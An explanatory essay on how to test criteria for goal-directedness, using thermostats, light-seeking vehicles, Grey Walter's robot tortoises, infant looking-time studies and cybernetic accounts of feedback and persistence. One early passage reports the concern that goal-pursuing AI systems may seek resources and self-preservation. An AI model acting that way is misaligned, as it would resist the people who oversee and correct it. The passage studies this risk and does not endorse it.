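# Testing criteria for goal-directedness on minimal agents

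## Goal criteria, simple test systems and a worked thermostat

Goal-directedness is the property of acting so as to bring about some outcome. People readily attribute it to one another, to dogs and to companies, and sometimes to machines such as boilers. A criterion for goal-directedness is a stated rule or measurement that determines whether a system is goal-directed, or to what degree. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists have all proposed criteria, but none is generally accepted. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, start from the observation that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

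Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the usual reason for wanting a criterion for goal-directedness. An artificial system that competently pursues a goal can behave badly in situations its designers never anticipated, and it may seek resources and self-preservation as means to its other ends. Regulators also have a use for a criterion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that sorts AI systems into levels of intentionality and treats the levels as governance thresholds. On its scale for purpose, level 0 is a purely reactive system with no representation of a goal. Anyone who ties obligations to such a level needs to know that the scale measures something. The question is older in biology, where it doesn't concern software. Bacteria follow chemical gradients, and so do some engineered oil droplets. Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal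 Model Explanations of Cognition*, remark that an observer who did not know the droplets were lifeless might think they were chasing food or avoiding harm.

A criterion for goal-directedness needs testing before anyone relies on it, and a large AI system is a poor place to test it. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small text mazes to a goal square. One version included a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The model may have had a second goal, or it may have gone for the key because text about mazes tends to treat keys as important. Nobody understands the model well enough to tell which, so if a criterion implied that it had a goal of collecting keys, nobody could check whether that was right.

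A minimal system is one so simple that an engineer or biologist can describe how it works in full, or nearly so. Nothing about how a thermostat works is left to discover, so a strange verdict on one must come from the criterion. A criterion that gives the wrong verdict on a thermostat shouldn't be trusted on a language model, but giving the right one is only weak evidence that it will work there.

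### The intentional stance and the thermostat's three beliefs

Most modern criteria descend in some way from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance uses what somebody built it to do, which is how people predict an alarm clock without opening it. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

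The intentional stance works on thermostats, since one can predict that the boiler will turn off as soon as the thermostat "believes" the room has reached the desired temperature. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, report that Dennett later called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the stance. They place it on a "knife edge" because a description of it as a reflex rule is about as short as one that uses a goal.

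But the strategy also works on a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett raises this objection himself and answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. However, engineers who understand thermostats do not need the stance to predict them either, and sufficiently clever Martians would not need it to predict us. Dennett replies that Martians who predicted a stockbroker's order particle by particle would miss a real pattern, which is that indefinitely many different finger movements would have placed the same order.

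In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) considers a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He concedes that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he ascribes them partly to be provocative. He argues that thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms, and that the ascribed beliefs vary less from one thermostat to another than the mechanisms do.

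He also found the vocabulary useful at home. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve had stuck.

In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), an unimpressed John Searle, the philosopher, calls McCarthy's claim his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the digital computer and says he admires McCarthy's courage. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a more substantive standard. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, but the goal unites them. A single thermostat does badly by this standard because it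 has one sensor and one switch, and one mechanical explanation covers everything it does. McCarthy's constancy appears only when someone compares many thermostats, so it better supports having a concept of thermostats in general than crediting any one thermostat with a goal.

### Watching, intervening and looking inside

Behavioural criteria, such as the intentional stance, use a record of what a system did. Orseau and colleagues turn the intentional stance into a calculation that compares a goal with a device description, which maps inputs directly to outputs without reference to a goal. Their approach can favour a goal even for a purely reactive system. They cite AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead. Its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is a shorter description. Luck and inability can both make behavioural records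 misleading. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is optimal for stopping the water, but it has no goal. Conversely, Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the skill, whatever its goals are.

Interventional criteria exclude the rock. An intervention is a deliberate change to part of a system or its world, made to see what else changes. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy (the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does) if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock stays the same size if the pipe is widened, whereas a firm sets a new price when told that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A thermostat fails the criterion because it carries on switching as before if its heater is swapped for a cooler.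 It passes only if its designers count as part of the system, since they would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler.

Internal criteria require researchers to look inside the system, which for neural networks usually means training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal activity or weights. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a coarse map of the maze from their language model, including rough positions for the model and its target. Whether a goal has any recognisable form inside a network is a harder question. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Those networks only sorted data points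 and never acted, so the result bears only indirectly on goals, but it shows that finding a system's task in its internals can be hard even when the system is tiny.

A thermostat has an identifiable set point, which is the value a controller is built to hold a variable at. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts the set point as a minimal mandate but denies that the thermostat is an agent, because it merely compares the temperature with the setting and never weighs whether the situation matters. All sides agree on how a thermostat works, but McCarthy grants it a goal, Dennett includes it as what he calls a "degenerate" case, and two later accounts of agency exclude it.

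### The test systems

Seven kinds of system, most of them far better understood than any language model, cover the range from no goals at all to real doubt:

- a stone, which falls when dropped and otherwise stays where it is;
- a thermostat, which switches a heater according to a temperature reading;
- a light-seeking vehicle, a small cart whose two light sensors drive its two motors so that it turns towards a lamp;
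- a bacterium, which follows chemical gradients;
- a fly, whose steering neurons compare its present heading with a goal heading and turn the body to close the gap;
- a maze policy, a small neural network that learned by trial and error to reach a target in a maze and whose parameters no longer change (a frozen policy);
- a biobot, a moving construct of living cells, such as a xenobot (frog cells) or an anthrobot (human airway cells).

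The living test systems are only relatively simple. A bacterium detects chemicals with a network of an estimated 8,000 receptors, in which two feedback cycles on different timescales compare the levels of attractants and repellents. Brancazio and Meyer doubt that any living system works in a simple way.

### What a sensible verdict requires

A criterion should agree with the clear cases. It gives a false positive if it attributes a goal to a stone, and a false negative if it attributes none to a person shopping for dinner. Most of the clear cases among minimal systems are systems without goals, so false positives are much easier to demonstrate than false negatives. The fly is perhaps the closest to a clear case of a minimal system with a goal.

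A criterion should also discriminate between cases that differ. If the lectern qualifies as goal-directed then, as Dennett says, anything does, and the term no longer distinguishes one system from another. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about behavioural criteria with the example of a cheese-craving stone, placed in a maze with some cheese. The stone cannot move, so it has no better or worse options, and its random and optimal behaviour are the same. A criterion that checked only whether behaviour matched the optimum would therefore give the stone a perfect score. Favouring more complex systems does not solve the problem, since McCarthy notes that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car.

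The last requirement is that a criterion give the same verdict when someone redescribes the same system. Dennett describes the thermostat without labels, as a mechanism that does K when A is not F enough, and observes that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He takes this to show how little its states mean. The example can also test a criterion. Moving the mechanism from the boiler to the tank changes what its goal would be about, if it has one, but doesn't change the mechanism, so the verdict on whether it is goal-directed should stay the same. The verdict may differ if we add the designers, as Kenton and colleagues do, because a thermostat plus its designers is a bigger system.

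One may object that this relies on intuitions about borderline systems, which deserve no authority because people see goals in almost anything that moves the right way. Brancazio and Meyer worry that if researchers decide in advance what must underlie a cognitive behaviour, their work may only reinforce folk psychology. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and hold that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a fit between a system and the framework somebody chose to model it with.

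The objection is right that neither verdict on the thermostat should count against a criterion. But criteria can still be tested on the stone, which nobody considers a borderline case, and for consistency. Even someone with no opinion about thermostats can see that a criterion should not call the mechanism goal-directed on a boiler but not on a tank. McCarthy similarly says that his own criteria for belief would be in trouble if widely different ascriptions all satisfied them, or if they allowed ascriptions far from our intuitions.

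McCarthy expected that two different sets of beliefs would rarely fit the same system equally well. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the text is very short. A thermostat's behavior is so simple that it resembles a very short text. McCarthy offers a second set of beliefs for it, one about what the temperature is and one about what it should be, and says it is not clear which set is better. Ties between rival descriptions should therefore be common in minimal systems, and a criterion that yields a tie there may be working properly.

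### The worked thermostat

The worked thermostat omits the middle band of McCarthy's thermostat, where whether the heat is on depends on whether it was already on, because that dependence complicates hand calculation. At each step, the thermostat receives a reading of cold or warm with equal probability and takes one of two actions, heat or off. The room ends in range only if the thermostat heats when the reading is cold and stays off when it is warm. Each step is a fresh trial, so an action affects only the outcome of its own step.

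Two readings and two actions allow four policies that involve no chance:

| Policy | When cold | When warm | Probability that the room ends in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | heat | off | 1 |
| Stuck on | heat | heat | 1/2 |
| Stuck off | off | off | 1/2 |
| Reversed | off | heat | 0 |

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the system is supposed to favour. The obvious utility function here gives 1 to a room in range and 0 to a room out of range, so the last column is each policy's expected utility. A device that tossed a coin at every step would also score 1/2, so success rate alone cannot distinguish it from a stuck switch. The reversed thermostat scores 0, but it responds to the reading just as closely as the working one does, and its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of keeping the room out of range.

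The standard record is 20 correct actions by the working thermostat, 10 after a cold reading and 10 after a warm one. Given the same readings, a coin-tosser would match all 20 about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰), so luck is a poor explanation. No window was open during the record, and the heater never did anything except heat.

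## How people see goals in moving shapes and simple robots

A stone counts as a clear case of a system without goals because everyone agrees that it has none. People who propose criteria often appeal to such agreement, so it matters how people make these judgements. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence on this, much of it from cartoons of triangles and balls, which have no goals.

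### The triangles and the door

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and filmed them, moving them slightly between shots. The film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows the shapes moving around and inside a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The other woman wrote about triangles and openings, but by her last sentence she was calling the large triangle "he".

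A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons, so the fact that they did is weak evidence. Their agreement on the details is stronger evidence. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. A third group of 44 got the same instruction but saw the film backwards, and their stories varied much more. They included a man trapped by Fate, an escaping prisoner, and parents quarrelling over a child.

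Heider and Simmel traced some of these interpretations to features of the movement. When the large triangle "hits" the small one, it stops on contact and the small one immediately starts moving in the same direction. Viewers take whichever moved first as the cause, so when the film is reversed, they see the small triangle hit the large one. When a triangle and the door move together while touching, their movement at that moment doesn't show which is pushing which, yet everyone saw the triangle move the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the triangle moving alone elsewhere in the film, which the door never does. They expected viewers to see the door push the triangle if the door had been the one that moved alone elsewhere, but they did not make that film.

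They also set aside the question of whether the viewers were right. Their own synopsis uses words such as "fight" and "chases", because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. The intentional stance simplifies the description in this way whether or not the cardboard shapes want anything.

### Infants and the needless jump

Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. Researchers can use this by showing an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, then changing something and timing how long the infant looks. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues applied this method to goals in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), and Csibra reviews that study and its successors in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003).

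Infants watched a ball jump over an obstacle and come to rest beside another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two endings. In one, the ball made the same jump over nothing, and in the other it rolled straight across. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the familiar jump (p < 0.05). If they had only remembered the movement, the straight path should have surprised them, since they had never seen it. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the moving ball from the start, so the jump never cleared anything, and the infants did not look longer at the jump.

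Later experiments hid one element at a time. In one, twelve-month-olds watched a large ball follow a small one, detouring around a gap too narrow for it, until both left the frame without a capture. When the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. In another film, a screen hid whatever a ball was jumping over, and infants looked longer when the screen was removed and there was nothing behind it (p < 0.01).

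Csibra concludes that infants see a goal when an action is an efficient way to reach its end state in its surroundings. He argues that this requires no idea of a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference between a goal and a desire with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." Csibra also notes that people with autism, who have severe difficulties in attributing mental states, attribute goals to animated shapes much as typical children do. So people can agree that a shape has a goal without agreeing that it has desires.

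Besides efficiency, infants use self-movement and responsiveness as cues to goals. The psychologist David Premack proposed that infants treat anything that appears to move by itself as having goals. Twelve-month-olds are more likely to attribute goals to shapes that start themselves than to shapes that another object launches. But they still tend to see a goal in a launched shape if its path is efficient, and nine-month-olds did so even after the experimenters had removed every sign of self-movement. Ten-month-olds treat an obviously mechanical robot as a partner in communication if it reacts to what they do. Beier and Carey (2013) found evidence that infants use different mechanisms to detect agents when an object responds to them and when they watch it respond to somebody else.

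### Goal attribution as planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the expectation of efficiency into a calculation. Their model first plans forwards. A traveller on a grid pays 1 for each step along a row or column and √2 for each diagonal step until it reaches its goal. Given a goal, the model gives each available step a probability that rises with its expected value. A parameter, β, controls how strictly: at high β the traveller nearly always takes the best step, at low β it often strays. Bayes' rule then runs the plan backwards:

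P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

A goal becomes more probable when the observed steps are ones that a traveller with that goal would probably have taken.

The same calculation applies to the thermostat. Suppose the only candidate goals are a room in range and a room out of range, equally likely at the start, with a utility of 1 for success and β = 2. A device with the first goal takes the correct action with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and a device with the second does so with probability 0.12. Each correct action multiplies the odds in favor of the first goal by e², about 7.4. After the 20 correct actions in the standard record, those odds are roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

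A thermostat that is stuck on, given the same readings, takes ten correct actions and ten wrong ones. The factors for the correct and wrong actions cancel, so the model ends at even odds between the two goals. It can't give "no goal" as an answer because that is not among the candidates. If we add "keep the heater on" to the candidates, the model assigns that goal to the broken thermostat with near certainty.

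Baker and colleagues compared the model with people's ratings. They used films in which a small circle moved across a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three marked spots, past a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 films, each paused partway, and rated how likely each spot was to be the goal. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and rated how likely each spot was to have been the goal at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 participants saw complete journeys and predicted the route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's ratings and four sets of predictions, where 1 is a perfect match.

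| Assumption about the circle | Present goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may make a stop on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row is a simple rule that uses the circle's current heading and ignores its earlier path. In the first experiment it did almost as well as the best planning model. The two gave different results in a few films where the circle went round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to spot B. The circle's latest step fitted A and B equally well, so the heading rule rated them about equal. People rated A nearly twice as likely, apparently because they took into account that a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap.

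No single set of assumptions fit people's judgments best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many goals can explain any path, and that a complicated goal can always fit better than a simple one. Their model therefore gives complicated goals a lower prior probability. People behaved similarly, inferring a deliberate stop more readily when the detour was longer and when several journeys passed through the same point.

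The participants had been told that the circles were members of an intelligent alien species, which limits what these correlations can support. The ratings show which goal people see once they have been told that there is one. Baker and colleagues treat the question of whether a moving thing has goals at all as a further problem, and Orseau and colleagues cite that gap as the reason for their own test.

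### Two sensors, two motors

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg presented thought experiments about very simple machines. Unlike a cartoon, these machines have a mechanism against which we can check a judgment that they have goals. According to teaching notes from the University of Sussex, each vehicle has a light sensor and a motor on either side, and a wire from each sensor to one of the motors. The wires either run straight back or cross over, and light makes the motors run either faster or slower.

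Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left of a vehicle, so that the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 1. A motor that speeds up with light runs at its sensor's reading, and a motor that slows down with light runs at 4 minus that reading. The vehicle turns away from its faster wheel.

| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of light | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Braitenberg's description |
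|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | straight | faster | 3 | 1 | away from lamp | a coward |
| 2b | crossed | faster | 1 | 3 | towards lamp | aggressive |
| 3a | straight | slower | 1 | 3 | towards lamp | loves the lamp |
| 3b | crossed | slower | 3 | 1 | away from lamp | an explorer |

Vehicles 2b and 3a make the same turn at the same wheel speeds. But close to the lamp, where both sensor readings rise, 2b accelerates and hits it, while 3a slows down and stops in front of it. An observer who sees hatred in 2b and love in 3a is responding to how fast the vehicle is going when it arrives.

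The psychological words can also lead to wrong predictions. When the lamp is directly in front of 2a, both sensors read the same, both motors run equally fast, and the "coward" drives straight into the lamp. This follows from the wiring, but someone relying on the word "coward" would not expect it.

The words are Braitenberg's own guesses at what observers would say, so they aren't data about observers. He did give a reason to expect such errors, which is that anyone can build a vehicle and watch what it does, but working out the mechanism from the behaviour is much harder. He thought that people who try it tend to overestimate how complicated the mechanism is. He called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", according to notes from Sarah Lawrence College. In a passage reproduced in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), he adds that many different mechanisms produce identical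 behaviour, so nobody can determine which one is at work without opening the box. The standard record of 20 correct actions could come from a bent strip of metal or from a computer that plans each action in advance, and if the two always acted alike, an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching.

### Elmer and Elsie

By December 1949 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter was showing the press two wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Walter's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953) describes their circuit, which has two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two amplifying valves that act as nerve cells, and two motors. In the dark, the steering motor turns the front wheel and photocell round and round while the tortoise creeps forward at half speed. Moderate light stops the steering, so the tortoise drives at full speed in whatever direction the photocell is facing.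 Stronger light starts the steering again, and the tortoise swerves off. When the tortoise bumps into an obstacle, the circuit alternates between its responses to darkness and to dazzling light, and the resulting turns and pushes usually get the tortoise past.

One newspaper said the tortoises felt hunger, had memory and could dance a jig. A BBC newsreel explained that when Elsie's batteries ran low she "automatically runs home to her kennel". Holland examined the surviving film in *The first biologically inspired robots*. Part of it runs at double speed, and in the scene where Elsie heads for her hutch, somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering, the mechanism that let her find the light, to keep her path straight. She looks most purposeful in this scene, where she makes the kind of direct approach in which infants see a goal.

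Elsie also had a pilot bulb, which went out whenever light stopped her steering. In front of a mirror, her photocell detected the bulb's reflection, so the steering stopped and the bulb went out. With the reflection gone, the steering resumed and the bulb came back on. This cycle made her jig about, and *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* recounts that Walter interpreted the dance as self-recognition. According to the University of the West of England, the bulb was originally meant to show that the steering was working.

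Walter, like Braitenberg, understood the limits of watching. He listed seven ways in which a brain of two cells could work: neither cell active, only the first active, only the second active, both active independently, the first driving the second, the second driving the first, or each driving the other. He wrote that an observer could identify the first four from behaviour, but would have to interfere with the system to identify the last three.

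### An over-sensitive agency detector?

One evolutionary explanation for why people see goals in moving shapes and simple robots is associated with the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett. An animal that mistakes wind in the grass for a predator wastes a little energy, but it may die if it makes the opposite mistake. It should flee whenever the chance of a predator, multiplied by the harm from missing it, exceeds the chance of no predator multiplied by the harm from fleeing needlessly. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the animal should flee at any chance above 1 in 101. On this hypothesis, people inherited a similarly low threshold for detecting agents, so they see agents and goals where there are none.

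The 33 women who saw living beings in moving cardboard fit the hypothesis of an over-sensitive agency detector, as do the infants who attributed goals to a ball with no sign of life. But showing that a detector is over-sensitive requires testing it on cases where it should not respond, and Heider and Simmel did not include a film of something like blowing leaves. Where the studies do offer something like that comparison, adults and infants respond selectively. Nobody treated the door as a character, although it moved repeatedly, and the infants in the control condition, who saw a self-moving ball jump, did not come to expect it to take an efficient path. If Beier and Carey are right, there is also more than one detector.

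It is also doubtful that many of the viewers believed their own descriptions. One woman in the first group described "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt" and regretted that she hadn't caught the dialogue. She was enjoying herself and knew she was watching triangles. The evidence supports the claim that people readily describe efficient or responsive movement in terms of goals, even when the thing moving has none. It is much weaker evidence that they believe the description.

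### How far human judgement can serve as a standard

Human judgement looks usable for deciding which goal a system has, supposing that it has one. People largely agree with one another, and a fairly simple model predicts their ratings closely. If a criterion implied that the circle was heading for B when nearly everyone judged that it was heading for A, the disagreement would need explaining.

The judgments of people who have only watched a system are weak evidence of whether it has a goal. In Heider and Simmel's second group, 97 per cent of people agreed about the character of a shape that was only a piece of cardboard. A criterion trained or tuned to match such judgments would presumably give the same false positives. The agreement about stones is stronger evidence because it rests on knowing how stones work as well as on watching them. Knowing the mechanism may not remove the impression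 of a goal (Braitenberg expected to have it about vehicles he had designed himself), but it lets people look for cases where the impression and the mechanism lead to different predictions, such as when the lamp is directly in front of the coward.

The cues people respond to may still help identify goal-directedness. Infants and adults both expect a thing with a goal to change its route when its surroundings change. Viewers of the films couldn't test whether the ball would do this, because the animator had set its path. With a thermostat or a robot tortoise, an experimenter can change the surroundings, for example by moving an obstacle, and see how the device responds.

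## Reaching the same end despite disturbance

One of the oldest tests for a goal is to disturb a system and see whether it still gets to the same place. A system that reaches one end from many starting points, and recovers when disturbed, seems to be aiming at that end. The engineers and philosophers who turned this idea into a criterion wanted a single rule that covered animals and machines without mentioning minds. Most of their trouble came from the example of a marble in a bowl, which settles at the bottom wherever it starts and returns there when pushed, but doesn't seem to have a goal.

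### Feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time an anti-aircraft shell arrived. It was not a success, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that act to close a gap. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, sorted behaviour with a series of yes-or-no questions:

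- Does the object supply the energy for what it does? If so, its behaviour is active. The flight of a thrown stone is passive.
- Can an observer interpret the active behaviour as directed at a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event? Then it is purposeful.
- Do signals from the goal correct the purposeful behaviour while it is under way? Then it is feedback behaviour, which they also call teleological.
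- Does the feedback behaviour anticipate, as a cat does when it runs to where the mouse is going to be? Then it is predictive.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal." They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they rely on examples to clarify it. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed toward any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo has its purpose built in.

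The feedback has to be negative, meaning that the remaining error controls what the object does next and moves it back towards the goal. A correction that is too strong increases the error. A machine that chases a moving light and overshoots will get an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and miss the light by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

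Purposeful behaviour can also lack feedback of this kind. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement by sight, so it misses if the frog moves after the strike has begun, whereas the torpedo would turn to follow its target.

The marble does surprisingly well here. Near the bottom of a round bowl, the force pushing it back grows in proportion to its distance from the centre, which is how an engineer might design an error-correcting device. The marble fails only the question about energy, since it supplies none. But that question excludes too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify a bird's soaring flight as passive behaviour because the bird uses energy that stays outside it. Under their scheme, only active behaviour can be purposeful, so a gull gliding home to its nest has no purpose. A thermostat is also passive unless we count the boiler, which supplies the energy, as part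 of it.

The thermostat in the worked example has no feedback. Its action never affects the next reading, so each step resembles a very short snake strike. To test it for recovery, we have to link the steps. Suppose the room is a whole number of degrees above or below the set point, and each step raises its temperature by one degree if the heating is on and lowers it by one if the heating is off. Starting three degrees too cold, the thermostat reaches the set point in three steps. If someone opens a window on the way and the room loses two degrees, it takes two more steps. The thermostat is the same device as before, and it has feedback only because the room's temperature now depends on its action.

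### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Later philosophers dropped the condition about energy and described the behaviour itself. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes two signs of a goal in the traditional account, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the end state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to changes that would otherwise keep it from that state. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, building on work by G. Sommerhoff, gave the example of water in the blood of mammals. When its concentration drifts from about 90%, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the concentration returns to that level.

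A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends at the bottom and returns there after a nudge. A pendulum with friction comes to rest at the lowest point of its arc, and does so again after a gust of wind. Both are plastic and persistent. Nagel accepted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would qualify as goal-directed, and that a concept that broad would be superfluous.

If persistence and plasticity are enough for goal-directedness, a broken regulator also qualifies, but with the wrong goal. In an ordinary room, a heater whose thermostat is stuck on warms the air until heat leaks out as fast as it comes in. If someone opens a window for ten minutes and then closes it, the room returns to the same uncomfortable temperature. By these criteria, the broken thermostat has the goal of keeping the room overheated.

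The two signs also miss some clear cases of goals. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that people often pursue a goal briefly before changing it or giving up. For example, someone who sets out to buy bread but goes home when it starts to rain briefly had a goal.

### Does Nagel's independence condition exclude the marble?

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent, so that at a given moment any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum fails this requirement because the angle of the string fixes the force that pulls the bob back.

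The difficulty is to say which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries six readings and rejects them all:

| What the reading requires | Bedau's counterexample | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature | False positive |
| At least two independent forces restore the end state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet | False positive |
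| Those forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other | False negative |
| The disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Any working regulator, since its job is to balance the two | False negative |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | A marble in a bowl, which loses that balance if someone shatters the bowl | False positive |
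| The link between them is not simple and direct | A pendulum with an absurdly complicated set of attachments | False positive |

The fifth reading is Nagel's own later version, and Bedau's case against it is the weakest of the six. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the steam supply. If the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. Bedau answers that the bowl holding a marble can be broken too. But disconnecting the governor removes only the link between the engine's speed and the arms' spread, while breaking the bowl removes the slope and the restoring force with it. There is no way to keep both the marble's position and the push of the slope while cutting the connection between them.

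Under this interpretation, the condition separates the marble from the thermostat. Cutting the wire between the thermometer and the heater allows any temperature reading to occur with any action. The four policies in the worked thermostat example are all physically possible ways of wiring it, but no wiring would make a marble roll uphill.

This condition still admits things without goals. Two water tanks joined by a pipe, for example, meet it as well as the governor does. Their water levels become equal from any starting point, and do so again after someone takes a bucketful from one tank. When the valve in the pipe is closed, each level can take any value.

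Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also requires value, though he offers this only as a necessary condition. A marble in a bowl could serve as an animal's organ of balance, or a person could use it to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases its behaviour contributes to a goal because it does somebody some good. The thermostat meets the condition because it benefits the people in the room. But the marble rolls the same way whether or not anyone benefits, so the goal seems to belong to the animal or the person rather than to the marble.

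Others say the difference lies in where a goal comes from. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda calls the goals of thermostats derivative because designers determine them. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) consider persistence too permissive a criterion, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable. They look instead to norms that arise from a system's self-maintenance.

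### Missing goals and too many goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that people pursue things that do not exist. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) gives his examples of the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, neither of which can send a signal to correct the search.

This is a serious problem for any criterion that requires signals from the goal. It matters less if the behaviour depends only on the difference between the present state and a final state, which is how Rosenblueth and colleagues describe it elsewhere in their paper. Suppose a thermostat is set to 30 °C in a draughty house that the boiler can heat only to 22 °C. The house has never been at 30 °C, but the boiler stays on because the thermometer reads below the setting.

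Persistence and plasticity are poor criteria for this house. It reliably returns to 22 °C, so judged purely by behaviour, that temperature is its goal. One could reply that the room would reach 30 °C with a bigger boiler. Okasha allows that such appeals to hypothetical behaviour may help, but prefers to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and that the system compares with its actual state. The setting on the dial is at least a candidate for such a state, while a marble has none.

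Scheffler's objection about multiple goals is that a system that reliably reaches one end usually reaches several others too. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C also holds the metal strip in its thermometer at a certain curve and keeps the butter on the table soft. All three conditions return after a disturbance, and a record of the behaviour doesn't show which is the goal.

When several goals fit the same behaviour, the best response is to separate outcomes that normally occur together. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. On Wright's account, this keeps both their light and their oxygen supply steady, and an experimenter can use a lamp to find out that they follow the light. Similarly, holding a candle under the thermostat's sensor turns the heater off, so the rest of the room cools and the butter hardens.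 This shows that the thermostat isn't holding the state of the room or the butter steady. The temperature and curve of the sensor's strip remain as candidates, and separating those would mean tampering with the strip. The method shortens the list of candidate goals but may not leave exactly one.

### Optimising systems

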